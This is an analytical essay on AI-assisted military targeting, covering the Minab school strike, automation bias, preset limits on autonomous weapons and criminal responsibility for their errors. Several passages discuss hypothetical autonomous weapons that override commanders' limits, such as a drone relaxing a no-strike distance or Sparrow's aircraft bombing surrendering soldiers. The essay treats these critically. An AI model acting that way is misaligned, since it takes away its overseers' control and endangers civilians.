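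CNN's sources give a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different programs or groups of staff. If CNN's sources are right, the main failure was that people ignored warnings, not that they relied too much on a machine.

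Reports also differ on how the school became a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on former military leaders who think the base came from a list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both could be true, since software can recommend a target that a person put on the list years earlier.

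Some critics have focused on Claude, Anthropic's language model, because it was part of Maven. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. No public evidence shows that the school was one of them. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but he did not present this as a finding of the inquiry.

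The evidence supports blaming an outdated record and poor checking, and gives some support to the claim that staff relied on Maven for a check it didn't perform. It does not show that AI mistook a school for a military base. Lawfare more carefully argues that AI lets an armed force act on bad data faster and on a larger scale. This is plausible, because a staff that attacks over 340 targets a day has less time for each one. But a reviewer who compared the target only with the official record would have approved it however long the review took, while a recent satellite photograph could have revealed the mistake in a minute or two.

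There is also little evidence that Maven has made attacks safer for civilians elsewhere. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the system's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased during that period, though the increase may have had other causes, such as more attacks or looser rules.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on people approving attacks. The most promising is probably to give reviewers evidence from a different source than the machine's proposal. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30 percent of errors, and an attack goes ahead only if both approve. If each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's, they would together approve 49 of every 100 wrong targets, compared with 70 for one reviewer alone. But if both rely on the same outdated record, they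 will tend to miss the same errors, and the number will stay close to 70. Calling a unit that can see the target would therefore help more than adding a third reviewer.

The experimental support for this is indirect. The cadets, who could check the aircraft for themselves, did much better than Holbrook's participants, who couldn't check anything, but the two studies differed in many other ways. Kahn and colleagues also cite general research on automation bias, in which the most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. It may also help if the second reviewer hasn't been working with the same software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people followed noticeably wrong AI advice and kept making the same errors after the advice stopped.

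Central Command has adopted some of these ideas since Minab. Its staff now use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets, and dozens of changes to Maven help it flag inconsistencies, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases. More warnings may also achieve little if CNN's sources are right that officials bypassed the old ones. Safer software would block any target whose record is older than a set limit until someone verified the record again. No public measurement shows whether the changes have reduced errors.

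*Showing uncertainty* has been partly tested. Cadets switched their answers after 8.5 percent of suggestions when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group from the public barely responded to this information. The descriptions covered the adviser in general and did not give the chance that a particular answer was wrong. A general disclaimer seems to have little effect, since people followed Holbrook's robot even though it said it could make mistakes.

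A warning tied to current conditions would be more useful. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, Maven's accuracy fell from roughly 60 percent to below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. A reviewer who knows this can be more skeptical in fog. Such a warning would not have helped at Minab if the software treated the old record as reliable, because the software could then have displayed high confidence despite being wrong.

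A commander could measure the catch rate directly by having staff plant false targets among the real proposals and count how many a reviewer rejects. With 20 planted errors, the weaker reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 6 and the better one about 18, a difference that would show up within a shift or two. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare.

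No published experiment appears to have tried planting fake targets for people who approve attacks to review. The fakes would have to be realistic, or reviewers would learn to spot them without getting better at spotting real errors. Engineers would also need to ensure that an approved fake could never reach a weapon. The method is therefore easier to use for a target list that staff prepare hours ahead than for a gun crew with seconds to fire.

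A *minimum review time* is simple to enforce, but it doesn't seem to have been tested directly for attacks either. It would stop a reviewer from approving names every few seconds and limit how many machines one person could supervise. But the time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. Holbrook's participants had no time limit and still usually deferred to the machine, and a longer look at the Minab record would have shown that it was old only if the reviewer checked the date. A better rule might require reviewers to record what they checked, such as the date of the latest image, before the approval button works.

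Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. Having people answer first is not enough, since participants in Holbrook's own studies did that and still abandoned their answers.

*Training* has the best evidence from people in uniform, though it comes only from a comparison between cadets and civilians. A short introduction to AI could even backfire, since people with a modest background in AI were more likely to follow its advice than people with almost none in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. Practice with false alarms seems more useful than general lessons about AI, because it addresses the weakness that the British inquiry found in the Patriot crew's training. To test this, researchers could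 randomly assign trained operators to practice with or without false alarms and later compare how many planted errors each group caught.

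## How can a commander control a weapon that picks its own targets?

When jamming cuts the link, or targets appear faster than anyone can review them, a commander's last chance to control a weapon is before launch. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI says the main concern about such weapons is that the user "does not know or choose the specific target". But the commander can still decide what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. If those limits are tight enough, the weapon may find few wrong targets.

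### Six limits

| Limit | Example of an order | Works without a radio link? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attack only tracked armored vehicles | Yes | Software mistakes a bulldozer for a tank |
| Area | Stay inside these four map squares | Yes | The drone miscalculates its position |
| Time window | Attack only between 4:00 and 4:30 | Yes | Civilians arrive before 4:30 |
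| Number of engagements | Launch six drones, one attack each | Yes | All six make the same mistake |
| Conditions for aborting | Break off if a person is within 50 meters of the target | Yes | The camera misses the person |
| Recall | Return when ordered | No | Jamming blocks the order |

Recall is the only control that lets a commander act on new information after launch, but unlike the others, it fails under jamming. A commander can partly compensate by changing the surroundings, for example by warning residents or closing a road. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats control of the environment as a separate kind of safeguard, alongside human supervision and limits on the weapon.

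The ICRC (2022) recommends most of these limits in a strict form. For example, it suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would include a missile launcher but not a house that fighters are using, and using the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Practice may be moving the other way, since the ICRC (2026) has warned of a trend toward looser limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack.

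A limit on target type works only as well as it describes the intended targets. Canning's rule that machines may attack weapons but not people is one such limit. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) imagines loitering munitions watching an enemy supply road. They might attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. The first condition is too loose, because civilians fleeing a battle also travel in convoys. Deveraux's other example, restricting the munitions to armored or tracked vehicles, is much safer.

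Limiting the number of engagements reduces the damage from a repeated error, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. If the software mistakes tractors for tanks, a commander who launches two drones and checks the results may destroy one tractor, while one who launches forty could destroy every tractor in the district.

### Doctrines on Aegis warships

The US Navy has used preset limits since the 1980s with Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews use "doctrines", rules for how the system should react to particular threats. A Navy specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

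A simple doctrine might tell the system to fire at anything that approaches from the north, flies below 100 meters, travels faster than 200 meters per second and doesn't identify itself as friendly. An airliner at cruising altitude would meet the speed condition but not the altitude condition. The crew could switch the doctrine on for a dangerous period and off when friendly aircraft are due.

In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese, who managed Aegis work at its maker, Lockheed Martin, said that the system could in theory operate fully autonomously and that crews decide how much autonomy to allow it based on how much they trust it. They tune it to the area and the likely threats. In a fast attack they can use "command by negation", meaning that the system proceeds unless someone stops it, but Calabrese conceded that there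 is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". The crew therefore makes most of its useful decisions before the attack.

According to a reader's notes on Paul Scharre's book *Army of none*, Aegis operators resemble programmers who know their doctrines thoroughly because they wrote and tested them. Even so, they rely on the automation only when they have to. Their caution is probably a large part of why the arrangement works, and a unit given ready-made software and half an hour of training wouldn't have it.

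Aegis also has advantages that a small drone lacks. Its crew stays with the weapon, and it can revert quickly to human control (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Carey thinks approval of every attack can no longer be the main safeguard, but his Lieber Institute article gives three reasons why doctrines alone won't control drones. Commanders can't keep resetting every member of a fast attacking swarm. A single flight may also cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground, each of which needs different rules. And changing the rules during a flight requires a radio link, but autonomy became attractive because that link can be lost.

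### Kill boxes and no-fire areas

Armies already permit or forbid the use of force by place and time. A kill box is a block of the map that commanders open for a set period so that aircraft or artillery can attack there without clearing each strike with everyone nearby. Commanders can also bar attacks within a no-fire area, which might surround a hospital or a refugee camp.

A pilot still has to identify what to attack inside a kill box, because the box doesn't make everything in it a lawful target. If an autonomous weapon replaces the pilot, protecting civilians depends more on the boundary. Carey is right that armies know how to draw and share such boundaries, but this experience doesn't show that a boundary is enough without the pilot.

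American decisions about earlier weapons suggest that the size of the search area matters a great deal. Deveraux describes an artillery shell, Sense and Destroy Armor, that released two submunitions on parachutes. Each scanned a circle about 150 meters across for armored vehicles. The Army fired these shells in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition designed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, about 9,000 times the area of that circle. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let operators supervise the weapon, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

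The search area can grow very quickly when the target moves. The Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew to where a ship was expected to be and then searched everywhere the ship could have gone since launch. That area is

search area = π × (ship's speed × time since launch)².

A ship traveling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour, an area of about 707 square nautical miles. After an hour the area would be four times as large, and more of the ships inside it would probably be merchant vessels. The Navy never used the missile in combat.

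A weapon that picks its own targets is easier to control in deep water than in most places on land. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a target. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

### Carey's map

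Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, proposed in August 2026 to combine doctrines with maps. He uses the word "program" for the target types, rules and level of autonomy that a weapon follows. His scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Each weapon receives certified ratings for how well it can carry out each program.
2. A commander divides the area of operations into cells and gives each a risk class.
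3. Each cell also gets an autonomy ceiling, which sets how much a weapon with a given rating may do there by itself, and a time window.
4. The crew loads the map before launch. The weapon then changes programs when it crosses a line or reaches a set time, without needing a message.
5. When a window expires or the weapon leaves the area it has permission for, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

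In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone certified to attack tanks could do so by itself during the window. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could choose its own target. Any other drone would need direct human control, so it couldn't attack there if jamming had cut its link.

The weapon can follow the map during jamming because it carries a clock and an inertial navigation system, which works out its position from its own movements. Small errors accumulate, so the estimated position drifts. Carey would not certify a weapon for autonomous use in a cell if its drift exceeded that cell's limit.

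One way to allow for drift is to leave a margin inside the boundary. Suppose a cell measures 2 by 2 kilometers and the drone's position could be wrong by up to 200 meters. It needs a 200-meter margin on every side, so

usable area = (2 − 2 × 0.2)² = 1.6² = 2.56 square kilometers,

or 64 percent of the original 4. If the drift grows by 20 meters a minute, the drone reaches 200 meters after 10 minutes. After 25 minutes the drift is 500 meters and only 1 square kilometer remains.

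Smaller cells can fit more closely around a village, but they lose more ground to margins. With a 200-meter margin for drift, four separate cells of 1 square kilometer would have only 1.44 square kilometers of usable space in total. Neighboring cells with the same permission don't need a margin between them, so this loss occurs mainly in broken-up terrain where people and targets are close together. The boundary also has to apply to the target and the blast, since a drone well inside its cell could see and attack a truck outside it.

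### When the map is wrong

The most serious objection is that civilians move after the commander has drawn the map. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters an empty cell once every six hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/6), which is 8 percent for half an hour, 28 percent for two hours and 86 percent for twelve.

Expiry times help only if they account for when someone last looked at the area. If a commander opens a half-hour window at 6:00 using a photograph from 4:00, the photograph will be two and a half hours old when the window closes, and the chance that a vehicle has entered rises to 34 percent. Carey's scheme gives every boundary an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry. It should also record the date of the newest image, because someone could sign off on an old record and repeat the mistake at Minab, where American forces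 relied on an outdated entry for a school.

A vehicle that enters the cell is in danger only if the software also mistakes it for a target, so the software's rating matters. Across 100 half-hour windows, about eight civilian vehicles would enter the cells. If the drones saw them all and wrongly attacked 5 percent, the expected number of wrong attacks would be 0.4. If snow raised the error rate to 20 percent, it would be 1.6. A rating earned in summer could therefore be badly misleading in winter. Carey is right that certification will never be perfect but is a challenge armies must face, but this doesn't tell a commander what to do in the snow. A rating should lapse outside the conditions in which the software was tested, just as a cell's permission lapses when its time runs out.

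Several writers argue that planning cannot replace control during an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that it fails when civilians are present and for targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about in advance. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* also rejects earlier human input as a substitute and suggests that weapons may need to operate at human speed. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) prefers that people supervise throughout and be able to intervene.

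Carey would reply that continuous supervision is impossible where jamming cuts the link. This explains why an army might want autonomy, but it doesn't make the attack lawful, since the commander can also decide not to launch. Carey's scheme would usually require human control in cells where civilians are known to be present, so he and his critics disagree mainly about cells that look empty of civilians. A commander's belief that a cell is empty is fairly reliable for open water or a trench line that drones watch all day, but much less reliable for a half-abandoned town.

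Limits set before launch are most convincing when the whole area is a military objective. In 2018 the American delegation to the United Nations gave the example of an autonomous weapon that could attack only inside an enemy headquarters complex. It compared this to artillery, which also strikes an area without selecting each person or vehicle in it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but can't justify banning them all. Even a headquarters may contain a medical tent or soldiers trying to surrender, so the commander would still need to set conditions for aborting the attack.

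Carey also claims that commanders can make the cells large enough for people to review each one properly. The workload could still be heavy. A sector 16 kilometers wide and 25 kilometers deep contains 100 cells of 4 square kilometers. If all of them were active and each needed a three-minute renewal every half hour, the renewals would take 600 minutes of staff time per hour. That would occupy ten officers full time, or 15 at a sustainable 70 percent load. With only 20 active cells, three officers would be enough at that load. A commander who can't spare them could use larger cells or longer windows, but either would make it more likely that somebody unexpected is inside.

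Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do, as long as a human makes the final designation. This could bring back automation bias, because an officer might defer to the AI about cells instead of targets, and one careless approval could permit many attacks. Still, the officer can do this work away from the fighting and can call a unit that is watching the ground. Carey's scheme seems better than approving targets every few seconds, provided commanders leave a cell closed when they lack recent information about it. Carey describes no trial of the scheme, so nobody knows how often commanders would do this.

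### Orders to a machine, or judgment at every stage

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, argues in Just Security that human control consists of many decisions made over a weapon's life. Engineers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set its targets, area and time limits. Operators guide it, watch it and end attacks that go wrong. Trabucco thinks that operators in some ways have the least control, since they may be overloaded, inattentive or too slow, although public debate treats them as the main safeguard.

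In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) focus on the relationship between a commander and a machine. They draw on "mission command", in which a superior explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. A machine would act under the commander's intent in much the same way, and could divide the mission among other machines. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, reports a similar, earlier US position that what matters is whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders".

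Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional ground robot that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to favor concealment over speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The robot asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour because the commander's top priority was to save the soldier, and the commander approves on hearing the news.

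This is sensible for an ambulance but would be dangerous for a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a convoy but not to attack within 300 meters of a village. If the convoy stops 250 meters from the village and the link fails, a drone that reasoned like the robot might relax the limit to destroy the convoy. Carey's fallback would instead restrict the drone further. So would the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which, Work explains, required a weapon that couldn't finish within the intended time to stop or seek an operator's input.

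Orders to a machine should separate preferences, such as arriving quickly, from prohibitions, which it may never trade away. Carey cites a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, to have commanders assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist. This risks treating prohibitions as preferences. Weights may suit a choice between two lawful routes, but no weight given to military advantage should override the rule against attacking civilians.

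An older version of "meaningful human command" avoids much of this difficulty. Devitt (2023), whom Hepworth and colleagues credit with the term, proposed "advance control directives" modeled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. The directives would set out well-bounded actions for a range of situations, which makes them closer to Carey's map than to a general statement of intent.

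Trabucco's account is more useful for checking a weapon because it identifies who can prevent which mistake. Engineers are responsible for the quality of the training data, and the commander is responsible for choosing the area. But people can be involved at every stage without anyone considering the place under attack. Deveraux argues more broadly that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. That standard would also count a landmine as under human control, so it is too weak to distinguish a careful attack from a reckless one.

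### What the commander needs to know

Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, includes understanding both the weapon and its environment among the main elements of control. Commanders need to know what the software tends to confuse, how quickly the weapon's navigation drifts, and what it does when it loses the link. They don't need to read the code, and Trabucco points out that they don't study the physics of bullets either.

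Most of a commander's control should come from testing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying weapons before the military awards a contract, so that commanders and Congress know where a system can be trusted and where it will most likely fail. A single accuracy figure can't show this. If testers need about 3,000 trials to show an error rate below one in 1,000, then testing three target types separately in each of four kinds of weather would take 36,000. Simulation can reduce the cost, but it may leave out the conditions that nobody anticipated. In an annotated copy of the 2023 directive, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Scharre notes that testing and training no longer have to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected, only to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording describes more accurately what tests can show, but somebody must still decide how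 much confidence is sufficient.

A *weapons review* examines whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to carry one out. The answer may depend on how an army uses the weapon, so commanders need to see the approval and its conditions. A software update can change what a drone recognizes, so Trabucco would have commanders oversee updates and seek a new legal review after a substantial change. A new version should also lose its old rating until testers have checked it.

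For *training*, Deveraux proposes a formal qualification for the people who plan and launch these weapons. It would combine classroom work with graded simulated missions, as the Army already does for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. Planners would also follow a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. A computer can easily catch some errors in the resulting orders. A project at NPS, the US Navy's postgraduate school, aims to check a robot's mission orders for contradictions before launch, though this can't detect a bad choice of area. For example, the check would flag an order to patrol until 12:30 and be back at base by noon.

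*Logs* let commanders learn from attacks they didn't watch. A useful log would contain the map and software version, the drone's estimated position, the image that triggered the attack and the software's confidence in it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also propose tying each AI system to a named legal person, with software checking the system's actions against that person's limits as it operates. Deveraux suggests a shared database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that units can learn from each other's errors.

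But an attack drone usually destroys itself, and jamming may stop it from sending any data first. The unit would then have no record of the attack beyond its own orders, which would be complete. Deveraux expects many strikes to go unobserved and suggests sending surveillance aircraft afterward, as the Ukrainians reportedly did near Bakhmut. It would be cheaper for each drone to send a single compressed image just before its dive, if the link allows. Where even that is impossible, a commander could keep the next launch small until someone has seen what the last one hit.

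## Who is responsible when an armed robot kills the wrong people?

When an autonomous drone kills civilians, the unit's orders usually show who launched it, but not necessarily that this person did anything wrong, since the drone chose the target and perhaps nobody expected that choice. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Whether there is a gap depends partly on the kind of responsibility. A court can convict someone of a crime, an army can discipline a soldier, and a state can owe compensation. Someone may also deserve moral blame even if none of these happens.

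### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote mainly about civilian machines such as elevators and robot pets. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator how it will behave, and so gives the operator control. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is at fault.
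3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behavior in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for everything it does.

An elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error will unavoidably make some errors, and might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias expects people to keep using such machines anyway, and wants the law to address the gap in responsibility.

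The claim about learning doesn't fit most armed drones well. An army can freeze the software before launch, and an attack drone that flies once for ten minutes has little time to learn. Frozen software can still surprise its users, but testers can estimate how often it makes mistakes. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But people are often responsible for taking risks they could estimate, such as driving with worn brakes.

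The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. He argues that:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills.
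2. The programmers can't answer for this attack if they disclosed that the machine might choose wrong targets, or if its choices reflect its experience more than its programming. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
3. The commander can't, because the order to attack no longer determines what the machine attacks.
4. The machine can't, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
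5. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to be fully responsible. He acknowledges that the weapons of 2007 were closer to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Artillery still seems the better comparison for today's attack drones, whose software picks out vehicles but doesn't weigh the burden of guarding prisoners. A weapon controlled by a general AI model would be closer to what Sparrow had in mind.

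### Answering for the launch

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that whoever launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for launching it. An officer who can't predict what a drone will attack at least knows that, and so has a good reason not to launch it. Sparrow objects that this treats a smart weapon like a dumb one and blames the officer for a choice the machine made. But the officer chose to launch, and the blame for that can depend on how much risk was apparent at the time.

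The child-soldier comparison mostly supports this reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. The prosecutors didn't have to show that he controlled each child's actions. But the court didn't convict him of any killings the children committed, so the comparison doesn't establish who would be responsible for a particular death.

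*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's picture of the machine is incoherent, because a machine that really made its own decisions would also be responsible for them. If the machine isn't responsible, the relevant decisions belong to the people who built it and sent it.

Even so, a careful officer could launch a well-tested weapon that kills someone innocent. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons for which this would be typical. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often nobody would be at fault.

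The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers already leave an accountability gap. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) discusses his examples of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank, neither of which is a war crime. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap. Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that armies may use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting process.

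Heller's comparison is the right way to judge whether machines would make accountability worse. But nobody has good figures for how often soldiers attack the wrong target, and Bo is right that a poor record among soldiers would not be a good standard for machines.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. That person would have a strong reason to insist on testing. The arrangement could work well for deciding who should resign, but it is a poor basis for a prison sentence, because agreeing to take the blame for a crime doesn't make someone guilty of it.

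### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a commander can be guilty in connection with crimes that subordinates committed without any order. Some lawyers have proposed using this doctrine to close the gap in responsibility.

Article 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, to prevent breaches, and to punish or report them where necessary. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they failed to take all feasible measures to stop or punish a subordinate's breach when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it. Their responsibility may be "penal or disciplinary", so not every failure is a crime.

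The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, defines a criminal version in Article 28, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. For a military commander, prosecutors must prove four main things:

- *A subordinate's crime.* Forces under the commander committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- *Effective control.* The commander had the practical ability to prevent the crime, punish it or report it.
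- *Knowledge or fault.* The commander knew about the crime or should have known.
- *Failure to act.* The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians. In December 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control them, although the charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known about them. The US Supreme Court refused to overturn the conviction, and the Army hanged him in February 1946. The Court held that the law of war requires commanders to take appropriate measures within their power to protect civilians and prisoners.

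Justice Frank Murphy dissented, partly because American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and then blamed him for losing control. Commanders whose drones keep flying after jamming cuts the link might make the same complaint, but it would be weaker because they can expect the jamming before they launch.

Modern law requires more evidence of personal fault. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* describes the doctrine as covering a superior "who fails in his duty by doing nothing" to prevent or punish crimes.

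The International Criminal Court first interpreted Article 28 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. Bemba, a Congolese politician, had sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its fighters murdered, raped and looted. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure. It also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. Courts should therefore ask what a commander could realistically have done, without relying on hindsight.

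### Why a drone is not a subordinate

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Alessandra Spadaro (2023), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argues that command responsibility can't close the responsibility gap because it concerns relationships between people. She starts with effective control. The trial judges in the Bemba case listed signs of it, such as the power to issue orders, withdraw forces and discipline fighters. A commander can withdraw a drone or restrict where it operates, but the same is true of any weapon, including a rifle, and that doesn't make the weapon a subordinate. The commander also can't punish a drone or refer it to a prosecutor. Effective control is the ability to carry out duties of this kind, so a commander doesn't have it over a drone in the legal sense.

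Spadaro's other main objection is that a drone commits no crime. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act, and a drone can perform only the act. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have argued that the act should be enough. They point out that superiors may still be liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptions among people, who can normally form the required intent, whereas a machine never can. Her answer is convincing, because without a guilty subordinate the doctrine would make commanders criminally liable for what may be accidents.

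Command responsibility still applies when people use a drone to commit a crime. If an operator deliberately sends it to attack civilians, a commander who knows about the plan and does nothing can be guilty too. But if the operator had no criminal intent because the drone chose the target unexpectedly, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented, so the gap in responsibility extends up the chain of command.

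The gap in responsibility may close after the first wrong attack. Spadaro argues that once the operator and commander know about a malfunction, a commander who lets a subordinate keep using the faulty weapon can be responsible for the war crimes that follow, provided the subordinate has the required state of mind. To avoid this, the commander may have to ground the weapon until engineers have fixed it.

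A warning gives a commander notice only to the extent that he or she can understand it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that commanders often lack technical expertise. Spadaro would address this by training both operators and commanders.

### Does recklessness count?

Prosecutors could instead charge the operator or commander directly with an unlawful attack. The main difficulty would be proving the required state of mind, which differs between the two treaties.

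| What the accused was thinking | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to attack civilians | Enough | Enough |
| Was virtually certain that the attack would hit them | Enough | Enough |
| Saw a serious risk and went ahead | Enough, according to the Red Cross commentary | Recklessness is not enough, though lawyers dispute whether a related standard is |
| Didn't see the risk, but should have | Not enough | Not enough, except for superiors under Article 28 |

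The disputed standard is *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil-law countries such as Germany. It roughly means foreseeing that civilians may die and accepting that outcome. A reckless person also foresees the risk but may hope that no civilians will die.

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) describes a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who fails to stop it. Even an operator who recognized the danger might escape conviction. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a provision on failures to act, and scholars disagree about how far the statute still covers them. The statute also doesn't define a separate crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between military and civilian targets. International judges have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, but that crime seems to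 require an intent to attack civilians, which the operator of a malfunctioning weapon usually lacks.

The case for including recklessness is that people who supervise autonomous weapons will more often knowingly risk civilian lives than intend to kill civilians. The main argument against it is that nearly every attack near civilians carries some risk, and the law permits civilian harm that is not excessive. A conviction should therefore require that the risk was unjustified as well as foreseen. Including recklessness would still leave gaps. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that most situations in which people work with such weapons would not meet a lower standard either, partly because autonomy changes what people understand about the attack.

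Military law covers more conduct. In the United States, a soldier can commit dereliction of duty through simple negligence, and negligent homicide is also a military offense. Commanders can impose lesser penalties without a trial, such as a reprimand or removal from a post. These penalties can end a career and don't require proof of intent, though they may seem minor after several deaths.

### Ten drones and three deaths

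Suppose a company commander releases ten autonomous drones for half an hour into an area that her headquarters has approved. The drones may attack only armored vehicles. Recent surveillance showed no civilians in the area. Jamming makes it impossible to recall the drones. One drone attacks a minibus and kills three civilians. The commander's country, like Britain, has joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute.

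**No known defect.** Assume that in testing the software wrongly attacked one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it encountered. If each drone happened to meet one such vehicle, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1 percent.

*The operator* loaded the correct map, launched the drones on a lawful order and couldn't stop them, so he committed no crime. If the link had worked and he had seen the minibus, he would have had a duty to call off the attack. Ignoring that duty could be a crime in countries that treat some failures to act as equivalent to actions.

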